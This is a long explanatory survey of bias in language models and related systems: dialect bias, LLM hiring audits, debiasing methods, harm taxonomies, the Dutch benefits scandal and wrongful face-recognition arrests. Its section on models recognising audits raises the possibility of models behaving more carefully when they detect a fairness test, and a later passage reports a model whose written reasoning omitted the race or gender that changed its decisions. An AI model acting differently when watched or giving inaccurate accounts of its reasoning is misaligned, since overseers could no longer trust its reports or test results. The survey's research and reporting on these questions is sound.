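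Hofmann and colleagues found that language models associated words such as "dirty" and "lazy" more strongly with African American English, according to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026). But the same models were comparatively positive when a prompt named African Americans. Haq and Saldías add that this contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. The dialect bias also affected judgments about jobs and crime, and it appeared in larger models too. One likely reason for the contrast is that human raters can easily spot an insult to a named group, but they rarely see two versions of a text side by side and notice that the model rates one writer lower.

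*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. Törnberg wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration, then rewrote each in African American English by applying a fixed list of grammatical features. Nineteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered yes-or-no questions about the texts. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in the dialect.

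| Question | Change | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77.4 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −68.8 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −30.5 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −17.9 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15.3 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9.1 points | 18 of 19 |

The same models rated Black-sounding names slightly more hireable than white-sounding ones, so an audit that changed only the name would have missed the problem.

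The question about tone is the weakest evidence of bias, even though it has the largest gap, because a professional tone in English conventionally means standard English. A model's answer could reflect that convention without judging the writer. The answers about the writer are much harder to excuse. Llama 4 Maverick's answers never described the writer of a standard introduction as likely to have been in prison, but they did so for 22% of the dialect versions of the same introductions.

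The experiment can't establish how much of this is about race. Several of the features on Törnberg's list, such as "ain't" and double negatives, also occur in the speech of many white Americans, and the test included no other low-status variety of English for comparison. Kondapally and colleagues cite research that found similar prejudice in language models against speakers of German dialects, which suggests a more general bias against nonstandard speech. In the United States such a bias would still fall heavily on Black speakers, but the remedy might be different.

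Kondapally and colleagues used 2,019 real tweets in the dialect, along with standard English versions written by annotators. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The researchers measured the gap between the two versions on each trait as the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated standard English more favorably on nearly every trait, but most of the gaps were small or moderate. The gap in articulation was among the largest, at about 0.6 to 0.7.

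The gaps generally widened when a model rated both versions side by side, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for uses such as ranking job applicants, where a model may process many texts at once. It may also help explain the size of Törnberg's gaps, because his models received the texts in mixed batches of ten. However, other versions of Llama did not consistently show the effect.

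In the side-by-side test, naming the dialects made the gaps even larger for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. This contradicts the simple account that post-training removes overt bias and leaves only covert bias. Kondapally and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to give the dialect and standard versions of a tweet the same score. When the model saw one tweet at a time, this training narrowed the gap for about half of the traits but widened it for others. The results were less consistent when the model saw the two versions side by side.

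Haq and Saldías found a different overt bias in Gemma 3, a Google model. When they asked it to complete sentences from Wikipedia given only their openings, it failed 7.5 percentage points more often if the user claimed to be a Black man than if the user claimed to be a white man. They attribute this to safety training that makes the model react to the mention of race. But about 98% of the failures across all conditions were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than refusals, so some may have come from misunderstanding the task. The other model they tested, Qwen3-VL, never refused. When only the dialect of the instruction signalled the user's identity, Gemma refused less often and both models' answers were somewhat less guarded.

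### What does a score predict?

A score on any of these tests may not predict what a model does in use. In an influential 2021 study, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four sets of paired sentences, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Many pairs did not make clear which stereotype they were about, or differed in more than the group mentioned, so it was unclear what a high or low score meant. Even a well-made pair measures only which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, and few people use models to compare sentences in this way.

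The format of a question can matter as much as its content. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) converted existing tests into two forms and gave them to 19 open models. In one form, the model judges a single person, for example by deciding whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher. In the other, it has to choose between Mary and James. They measured the model's lean as the probability of one option minus that of the other, so a lean of 0.26 in a direct choice means a split of 63% to 37%.

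On ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, Llama 3.1 70B leaned towards the stereotype by 0.26 when it had to choose between people, but by only about 0.02 when it judged each person separately. On another test, which offered something desirable to a man or a woman, it favoured women by 0.77 in direct choices but showed no lean in separate judgments. Reasoning step by step made these leans larger. When the prompt contained enough information to settle the question, direct choices and separate judgments gave similar results.

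Marcuzzi and colleagues also warn against treating neutral answers as proof of fairness, because the few answers that are not neutral may still lean one way. Their results only partly support this warning. On BBQ, models that could decline to choose did so 80% to nearly 100% of the time, and in nine of the ten main models, the lean among the remaining answers also shrank by more than five points. A model that nearly always declines an unanswerable question is behaving well if its users let it decline, but a recruiter who needs a shortlist of five may not let it.

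A forced-choice test can reveal a preference that a model would act on if it had to choose with too little information, but it can't measure how often that will happen. One clear failure is still enough to refute a claim that a model has no bias, whatever its other scores.

The best reply to the objection is that some tests already resemble real use, so they don't need to predict it. People ask language models for stories, and if the characters are stereotyped, readers see the stereotype. Companies and researchers also use models to label and rate texts, which is what Törnberg's models did. The prompts are still artificial, so these tests can't show how often real users get such results, but they are much closer to real use than tests based on lists of words. To test decisions about people in a similar way, researchers can give a model realistic applications and compare its decisions.

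## Tests of decisions about individual people

The standard test for discrimination in hiring is the correspondence audit, in which researchers submit applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name. Social scientists used it on human employers for decades before anyone tried it on a language model, so the models can be compared with a human baseline.

### The human baseline

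Records of real applicants can't settle whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about an applicant that researchers don't. Some early studies sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews instead, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was about. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) avoided both problems by sending résumés instead of actors. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly assigned names such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker to half of the résumés and names such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones to the other half. Strong résumés were therefore no more likely to have white-sounding names, and any reliable difference in callbacks had to come from the names.

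Résumés with white names got about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did. Names can also suggest social class, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relation between a name's callback rate and the education of the mothers who chose it.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the test on a much larger scale, sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest American companies. The companies contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

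Companies varied widely around the average. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often on average because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

### A reversed gap in newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the same design to 14 language models. The researchers created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real job advertisements. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

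Both applicants in a pair usually got the same answer, so only the other pairs can reveal a preference. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, there were 1,396 of these. Only the white name got a "yes" in 953 of them, and only the Black name in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

If race made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test checks this with the formula

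(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the two counts. By chance, the result exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is about 186. For GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model from March 2026, the counts were 871 and 904, which gives about 0.6.

The table shows the results for half of the models. "None" means that the gap was not statistically significant.

| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
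|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points for white names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | None | 5.80 points for women |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points for Black names | 1.85 points for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points for Black names | 0.84 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
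| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | None | None |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 points for Black names | 0.67 points for women |

None of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias, ten favoured women.

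In percentage points, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was almost identical to the human one, but the comparison is rough because the model answered "yes" for 91% of applicants, while the companies contacted 24%. As a share of callbacks, the model's gap was about 2%, against 9% for the companies. The model's gap was much larger as a share of rejections, since it turned down roughly 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with white names.

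Names can also affect individual decisions when the average gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences favoured each race about equally often. Some of this is probably noise, because models do not always repeat an answer even at temperature zero. The rest would mean that applicants can still lose an interview because of their name, though without a pattern that favours one race.

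These results are weaker evidence than they seem that bias has reversed between generations, because they include only one older model. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, also tested GPT-3.5, along with seven other early models, and got the opposite result. They used real applications from 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews, and changed the names, pronouns and other signals of race and gender. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than white ones. GPT-3.5's disparities were about average for the group. So the same model, or at least the same model family, favoured different groups in different tests.

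### No clear gap in five current models

The most thorough test of current models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found no clear bias in either direction. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They paired each of 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients with 40 names that signal race and gender. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked cases in groups of four.

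The researchers planned 36 tests, one for each combination of three areas, three question formats and four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women with men). About two of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none of the 36 results was significant.

A null result means little if the test could not have found a bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial biases of known size to the emergency rankings and checked whether their method recovered them. It measured an added bias of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not distinguish added biases of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The audit can therefore rule out large gaps in those rankings but not small ones. The audit was more precise for yes-or-no hiring decisions, where the racial gap was 0.2 points and the range of plausible values stopped at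 about half a point, compared with a gap of 2.1 points for human employers.

The closest thing to a racial preference was in the hiring ratings, where applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. Being listed first of four applicants improved an applicant's ranking by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest effect of race or gender. The data are too noisy to show that list order matters more than race or gender, but an employer who worries about those effects should also worry about list order.

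This result conflicts less with the reversed gaps than it seems to. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both audits. It favoured Black names by 1.04 points over 48,048 decisions in Gao and colleagues' audit. Vohra and Ravikiran asked each model for only 480 yes-or-no hiring decisions, so they could easily have missed a one-point gap in a single model.

### Salary estimates and choices between two people

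Other studies still find gender gaps, and in opposite directions. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether the prompt described an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert trained in fairness.

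However, the versions differed in more than the name. A female version might describe an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the matching male version a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate the effect of the stated gender from that of the wording, Keita and colleagues also paired male names, titles and pronouns with the female wording, and female ones with the male wording, in 300 of the résumés. They ran this test on four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available.

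A male name, title and pronouns raised the pay estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models with the ordinary recruiter, but only in Llama, by 2%, with the senior expert. Stereotypically male adjectives and job roles raised it in every case, by 1% to nearly 3%, so they account for much of the headline gap. Some of them, such as "technical lead", could reasonably affect pay. The wording still matters in practice, because people often describe women as warm and men as decisive in letters of recommendation. But the models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so the percentages may not hold for models employers can buy today.

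When models have to choose between a male and a female job candidate, they tend to choose the woman. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each model saw every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. A model that ignored the names would choose the same CV both times, and so pick each gender half the time. The models chose women 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favored women. Models would produce about the same average if they chose the woman regardless of her CV in about 14% of pairs and ignored gender in the rest.

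The preference for women was stronger in professions where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48. A stereotype about who does which job therefore seems to add to the general preference. The order of the CVs had an even larger effect, since the models chose the first one 63.5% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and some had written the CVs.

### Why the results disagree

A model's age is only part of the explanation. The newest models seem to have smaller gaps, but no study has tested many old and new models on the same real applications. GPT-3.5's opposite results also show that age alone does not determine the direction of the gap.

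Results also depend on how a test signals race. A name is a weak cue, and the same models that slightly favoured Black names in Törnberg's experiment judged writers of African American English much more harshly. Even two tests that use names can give conflicting results for the same models. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reported that white names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of its tests, but the majority could favour Black names when the names were matched for frequency in a different way. The study tested embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into vectors and measure how similar they are, and do not answer questions. Its result is a useful warning about résumé search, but it is now mainly of historical interest and provides little evidence of how a current chatbot would judge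 an applicant.

A model can also favour different groups depending on the task. GPT-4o mini invited women to interviews slightly more often than men, yet it gave the male versions of Keita and colleagues' résumés higher salaries. The gendered wording probably explains most of that contrast, because the name, title and pronouns alone did not raise this model's estimates. The tasks also differ because a salary estimate is partly a forecast of what employers pay, and women do earn less than comparable men. A model could forecast this correctly, but an employer who used the forecast as an offer would maintain the pay gap.

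Question format is another possible explanation. When Rozado's models scored each CV separately, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, a negligible difference. But when a model has to choose between two similar candidates, a tiny preference can decide the outcome. In a 2026 study of charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that the format could reverse the direction of bias, with models favouring minority applicants in separate ratings but penalising some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for this reversal in hiring, lending and medicine and did not find it. However, they allowed ties, so their result does not rule out a reversal when a model has to rank everyone in a strict order.

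Realistic details can reveal a bias that a simple test misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that models showed almost no racial or gender gap when a simple hiring prompt told them not to discriminate. They then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description and the same instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female applicants.

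Removing Meta's language about welcoming people from all backgrounds, the most obvious possible cause, made little difference. The instructions against discrimination may have contributed, since the main experiments always included them.

An audit can also create the appearance of bias by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded one of their instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. Their sampling caused this difference by assigning Black names to weaker applications more often in that part of the experiment. On the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

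### When a model recognises a test

A model could also show no gap because it detected the test and answered more carefully than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four résumés that were identical except for the names, which is an obvious test of fairness, and the models always ranked them equal. When they later showed the models the same requests and asked what they were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias.

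These ties do not show whether the models were hiding a racial preference or had none. The models also ranked all four résumés equal when the résumés differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they again described 89% of the requests as fairness tests. Besides, a tie is the right answer for identical applicants.

The researchers therefore disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, so that no single request looked like an audit. The models never ranked all four applicants in these groups as equal, and in free-form answers they described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. There was still no significant racial gap. This is the best available evidence that current models treat names equally even when they are not obviously being tested.

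Multiple-choice questions can greatly overstate how often models recognize a test of bias. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of five options, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised groups, but also for 74% of similar groups that contained no racial or gender contrast.

In tests that present one applicant at a time, the results are unlikely to be explained by models recognizing a fairness test. The models described almost none of the single applications that way in their own words.

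### Removal, concealment and overcorrection

A developer who reduces a measured bias may have removed it, concealed it or overcorrected for it. If the bias is removed, the signal of group membership no longer affects the decision, however a test presents it. If the bias is concealed, the effect disappears from simple tests but remains in others. If the developer has overcorrected, the model now favours the group it used to disadvantage.

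The results from Vohra and Ravikiran fit the removal of name bias fairly well, at least in hiring, because the gap stayed small in three formats and in the disguised test. They do not show that racial bias in general has been removed, since models can still mark down African American English. In that sense the dialect results look like concealment, but it need not be intentional, because developers who train against the best-known test may leave less familiar biases in place.

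The hiring gaps in favour of Black and female applicants look like overcorrection, and Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutral and later brought some of them back. This is plausible for the three OpenAI models, which went from favouring white names to favouring Black ones to showing no gap. But the cause is only a guess, since the study compared finished products from different years. A proper test would follow one model through each stage of its training, as Gadhia and colleagues did with life stories. Karvonen and Marks also found gaps that favour Black and female applicants, but these appear only in realistic prompts.

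A small reversed gap is hard to justify as a way to offset discrimination by human employers, because the applicants who gain from the model are often not the people who lost elsewhere, and those it disadvantages have usually done nothing to deserve it. Favouring applicants by race in either direction is also disparate treatment under American law.

### Instructions, blinding and internal edits

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests this on GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model with 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Each case has versions for two genders and four racial groups, and one that mentions neither gender nor race. The last version shows what the model decides without that information.

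The researchers measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" over "no". The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from the answer to the version without race or gender, so the ideal value is zero.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
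| Answer a version without them, given in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from truly blind ones. A distance of 3.85 is a 47-fold change in the odds, though this may not change the decision if the model was already nearly certain. The instructions narrowed the average differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people after each of the first three instructions. In a case about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 at first leaned towards men, but it leaned against men when the prompt told it to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender.

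People also have difficulty setting aside what they already know, but a model can send the question to a copy of itself that never received the information. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for this, which let them remove race and gender from a prompt and submit it to a fresh copy. When the researchers supplied the blind copy's answer themselves, the models mostly followed it, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

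The models used the tool much less reliably when its use was optional. GPT-4.1 used it in 24% of cases when the prompt told it to ignore race and gender, and never when the prompt merely said not to discriminate. The Qwen model often left "he" or "she" in the text it passed on. An employer would do better to build the blind copy into the software than to rely on the model to use the tool.

Blinding also works less well on real applications. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and references to husbands or wives from the teachers' files, but models could still infer race and gender accurately from what remained. Removing these details did little to change which groups got high ratings. Blinding works best for short cases in which a word or two carries all the information about the group.

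Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information from inside the model instead. They gave the model texts that differed in race or gender and recorded its hidden states, the vectors it computes as it reads. The difference between the average vectors for two groups gives a direction, much like the line from "she" to "he" in a word embedding. While the model reads an application, the software then moves every hidden state to the midpoint of that direction:

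v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

v is the original vector, u is the direction, scaled to length one, v · u is the position of v along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose the average position is 3 for men and 1 for women, so that b is 2. An applicant at 2.8 and another at 1.1 both move to 2, and the rest of their vectors stays the same. The two applicants therefore no longer differ along u in the later steps of the computation.

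In four open models, the edit brought every gap below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Before the edit, models favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The edit shrank this gap even though the researchers had not used these affiliations to find the direction, which suggests that the direction captures more than a list of names.

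For most models, the edit caused only a small drop in scores on a standard test of general knowledge. Scores fell by half a point or less in two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the other two. The larger obstacle is that an employer who rents a commercial model can't edit its hidden states, so only the developer could apply this remedy. The study also covered only Black and white applicants and men and women, and an edit for race and gender would not necessarily reduce bias based on age, disability or dialect.

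Reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for any of these methods. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either one.

### What simulated applicants cannot show

Kline and colleagues sent their applications to real companies and counted the replies. The audits of language models use prompts that researchers wrote, and nobody gets or loses a job as a result. An employer may use a different model or different instructions, apply a strict cut-off, or have a recruiter make the final choice. Recruiters are not a reliable safeguard, because people often follow biased advice. The lawsuit against the hiring-software company Workday concerns a product already in use, which these audits did not test.

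Name tests also leave out most of the ways real applicants differ. A screening system that deleted every name and then marked down anyone who took three years off to raise children would pass a name test and still reject more women. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a correspondence audit usually gives a conservative estimate of how a system affects different groups, because it holds everything constant except the signal of group membership.

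The alternative is to compare selection rates among real applicants. New York City requires employers to publish such figures for automated hiring tools, and federal guidance has long treated a selection rate below four fifths of another group's as a warning sign. But a gap may reflect real differences in experience rather than bias, a problem Gaebler and colleagues had with their own 801 applicants. A regulator would therefore need both a comparison of selection rates to see who is selected and an audit that swaps names to isolate the effect of the name.

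Small average gaps could also matter more when software makes the decisions than when people do. When some companies discriminate and others don't, a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. If many companies used the same model with similar instructions, the applicant would face the same preference each time. Tests with invented applicants can't show how often that happens, because it depends on which models employers use and how they use them.

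## What counts as harm, and the documented cases

Audits with invented applicants cannot show harm. That takes real people, and some agreement about what they can lose.

### Kinds of harm

The usual classification of harms comes from a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. A system does allocative harm when it unfairly denies members of a group an opportunity or resource, such as a job, loan or flat. It does representational harm when its outputs demean, stereotype or leave out a group. Gizmodo reported that Crawford, then at Microsoft, presented both ideas the same year in a keynote at a leading machine learning conference.

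Early research on fairness mostly dealt with how systems allocate things like jobs and loans. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) points out that systems that process images or language often don't allocate anything. They influence what people believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society. For example, search engines have returned more pictures of men than of women for "doctor", and pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls".

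*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) divides representational harm into narrower types, including stereotyping, demeaning and erasing groups. Other types include denying people the chance to say who they are, as when software assigns someone a gender, and treating social categories as if they were facts of nature.

A system can also work worse for some people than for others. Examples are the skin-diagnosis models that do badly on dark skin and any voice assistant that often misunderstands an accent. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses the term "capability fairness" to mean that a model performs equally well for every group, unless there is a good reason for a difference. It includes this category partly because performance gaps are easy to measure and might lead to harm later, whereas researchers rarely measure how language-model text affects people in the real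 world.

Worse service can therefore be a harm in itself or only a sign that one may follow. A person who has to repeat every command to a voice assistant loses some time and patience. A patient whose melanoma goes unrecognised may lose much more, and the poor service is then also an allocative harm.

### Stereotypes that nobody acts on

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a criminal, gets one of a Black man, and closes the window. No employer or police officer ever sees the picture, so it is not obvious that the system has harmed anyone.

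*Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports Crawford's view that portraying Black people as inherently more criminal is a harm whether or not anyone uses the portrayal in a hiring decision. The philosophy of language offers some support for this view, because it separates what a speaker does in saying something from the effects on those who hear it. Someone who insults a colleague, for example, has insulted him even if the colleague only laughs. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) applies this distinction to AI outputs. On this view, a picture that portrays Black men as criminals demeans them as soon as the system produces it, whatever its later effects.

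The other answer is that harm leaves somebody worse off. If the picture changed no one's beliefs and no Black person saw it, it is hard to say who was harmed. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* contrasts two taxonomies of system behaviour with Jennifer Chien and David Danks's taxonomy of impacts on the world. A critic who follows Chien and Danks has to find an effect, such as a user feeling humiliated or a viewer coming to believe something false about a group.

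The effects-based answer is better for judging the immediate-risk view. If every stereotyped output counted as an injury, AI would by definition already be hurting people, and nobody would need to look for victims. A stereotyped picture may still be wrong, as it was wrong to ask John Hope Franklin for a coat, and a developer has reason to fix it.

Harm can also occur without a decision. People can feel an insult, and the experiment with image searches and workers' ages suggests that pictures can shift beliefs. Even a small shift could add up over millions of searches. Stereotypes can also lead to allocative harm later. Abbasi and colleagues worked out how this happens when a model learns from stereotyped data, though they tested their remedies only on synthetic data.

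### What a case has to show

To establish that a biased system did someone an allocative harm, a critic needs evidence for four things:

1. The system's output was biased.
2. Somebody used that output in a decision.
3. A person lost something because of the decision.
4. Without the biased output, that person would not have suffered the loss.

For a representational harm, an audience takes the place of the decision.

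The care summaries that understated women's needs meet only the first condition, because Rickman did not trace them to any council's decision. The hospital program that predicted cost instead of illness meets more of the conditions, since hospitals used its scores to choose patients. But the study could not identify any particular patient who would have had a nurse if the program had predicted a better target.

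That last step is often impossible even when the harm is certain. Suppose a bias in a landlord's screening software cuts the number of Black applicants it approves from 60 in 100 to 50. Ten people have lost a home because of the bias. But the software rejected 50 applicants, and 40 of them would have been rejected anyway. If nothing else distinguishes them, each can show only a 20% chance of being among the ten, while civil courts generally require more than 50%. Disparate-impact claims ease this problem because they start from the effect on the group.

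### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a predictive model to choose which benefit applications to check. Amnesty International described the model in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). It gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1, and those with the highest scores went to an official, who did not learn why the score was high. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and lacking it raised the score.

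The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Eligibility for the benefit depended on lawful residence, not Dutch nationality, so the information was unnecessary for the model.

The tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule, without which a check would have been little more than a nuisance. Parents who could not document a small part of their own contribution had to repay the whole year's benefit, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the result an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month later.

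Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied for compensation, and officials had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. These totals include parents whom the model did not select, though people often quote them as the number of families an algorithm ruined. No published data show how many parents the model selected. Human investigators, for example, chose the 232 families in the 2017 National Ombudsman report that first made the case known. The tax authority had stopped those families' payments because it suspected the childcare agency they all used.

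The bias is an official finding and the losses are undisputed, but it is unknown how much of them the model caused. The model mainly affected who got checked. If officials had removed nationality from it and carried out the same number of checks under the same rule, they would have ended the discrimination but left most of the damage, because they would have ruined some Dutch parents instead of some foreign ones.

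### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Police use face recognition to try to identify an unknown person, usually from a security camera image. The software turns the face into a list of numbers called a template, compares it with the templates of stored photographs, and returns the most similar faces with a similarity score for each. A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman.

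If the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, every face the software returns belongs to someone innocent. The system in Dillon's case held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driver's licence photographs. If only one stranger in a million looked enough like the culprit to count as a match, a search of that size would still return about 38 of them.

Police then often show a witness a photo lineup, which isn't independent of the software's match. They choose the other photographs for their likeness to the person the software found. The software picked that person for his likeness to the culprit, so he will usually look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup. When the witness picks him, the same error looks like two pieces of evidence. According to the ACLU, this happened in more than half of the known cases.

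In April 2026, Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, named 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a false match. By June the count was 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The latest person added was Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

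Two further cases bring the total to at least 17. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a supermarket manager in Jacksonville whom deputies handcuffed at work and accused of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) covers Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank.

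The true number is probably higher, because these cases take years to surface. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, and the public learned of it in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's arrest, also in 2021, became public only in April 2026. Someone who pleads guilty, or never finds out that police used the software, won't appear on any list.

The ACLU campaigns against the technology, and its complaint contains allegations that a court has yet to test. But the basic facts in these examples are hard to explain away:

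| Person | Arrest | Time in custody | What should have raised doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | February 2019 | 10 days | He was miles away, and DNA and fingerprint results were still to come |
| Michael Oliver | July 2019 | 3 days | He had full tattoo sleeves, unlike the suspect |
| Kimberlee Williams | June 2021 | 6 months | She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland |
| Robert Dillon | August 2024 | Overnight | He lived over 300 miles from a restaurant where the suspect was a "regular" |

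The last three links of the chain are unusually strong in these cases. Police had no other reason to suspect a grandmother in Oklahoma of bank fraud in Maryland, so without the match she would almost certainly have stayed free.

Each of these arrests needed both a false match and a careless investigation, so the software was partly responsible, although some of its defenders blame only the police. The police did have many chances to avoid the mistake, and department policies already required officers to treat a match only as a lead. Better reviewers may not solve the problem either, since the ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% among professional face examiners on simulated tasks.

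A court may still refuse to hold anyone liable. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after the victim picked her photograph from a lineup. A judge ruled against her in 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025). By then Detroit had paid $300,000 to another man after a false match and had stopped making arrests based on such lineups. But in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing.

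### Whether the false matches were biased

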